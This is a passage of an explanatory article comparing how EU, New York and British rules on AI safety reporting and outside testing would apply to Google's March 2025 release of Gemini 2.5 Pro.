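Under the EU's AI Act, a company has even less scope to delay its duties by calling a model "experimental". Those duties begin when the company places the model on the market, which means first making it available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, "whether in return for payment or free of charge". The Act exempts testing and development only before that point, so Google could not rely on the exemption once it had offered the model to anyone in Europe with an account.

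The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold, so Gemini 2.5 Pro is more likely to fall under the European rules than under California's. Developers of systemic-risk models have to evaluate them and reduce the risks. They can show that they comply by following the code of practice published in July 2025, which Google signed.

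Under the code, a developer sends a detailed safety report to the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for the Act, by the time it places the model on the market. The developer may take up to 15 more business days if it submits an interim report and the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. Counted from 25 March 2025, the extra time would have ended on 15 April, the day before Google published its first card.

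But that report goes to the regulator. The code requires a public summary only if, and as far as, one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it sets no publication date. Google could have given the AI Office everything on time, released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card and still complied. European officials would have known about the cyber alert if Google had found it by then, but users and businesses would have known no more than they did in 2025.

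The code is stricter than the Seoul commitments on outside testing. A signatory must have qualified independent evaluators examine the model for systemic risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the company looked for evaluators early enough and found none suitable. Under this rule, Google would have struggled to justify having no outside testing before the March release, since it found several groups to test the May preview.

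The Commission gained the power to fine developers on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine for serious cases is 3 per cent of revenue, or about $10.5 billion for Alphabet based on its 2024 revenue. A regulator would be very unlikely to impose that for a report three weeks late, but the maximum is far larger than California's. Models already on the EU market before August 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, have until August 2027 to comply.

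### New York and Britain

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Under that version, giving access to a model counted as deployment unless the access was reasonably necessary for purposes such as developing or evaluating the model. Google would have found this test harder to meet than California's, because evaluating its model did not require giving hundreds of millions of people access to it. The bill set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

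Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to California's law and cut the fines. From January 2027, a repeat of the March release would therefore probably break New York's rules for the same reasons as California's. Neither law is entirely secure, because President Trump ordered the Justice Department the same month to challenge state AI laws in court.

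Britain still had no comparable law in October 2026. TIME noted that the government had reportedly delayed its plans for one to align itself more closely with the Trump administration. The delay came in February 2025, a month before Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. A company could repeat Google's March 2025 release in Britain without breaking any specific duty to report on a model's safety. But British MPs can read the reports that California requires developers to publish online.
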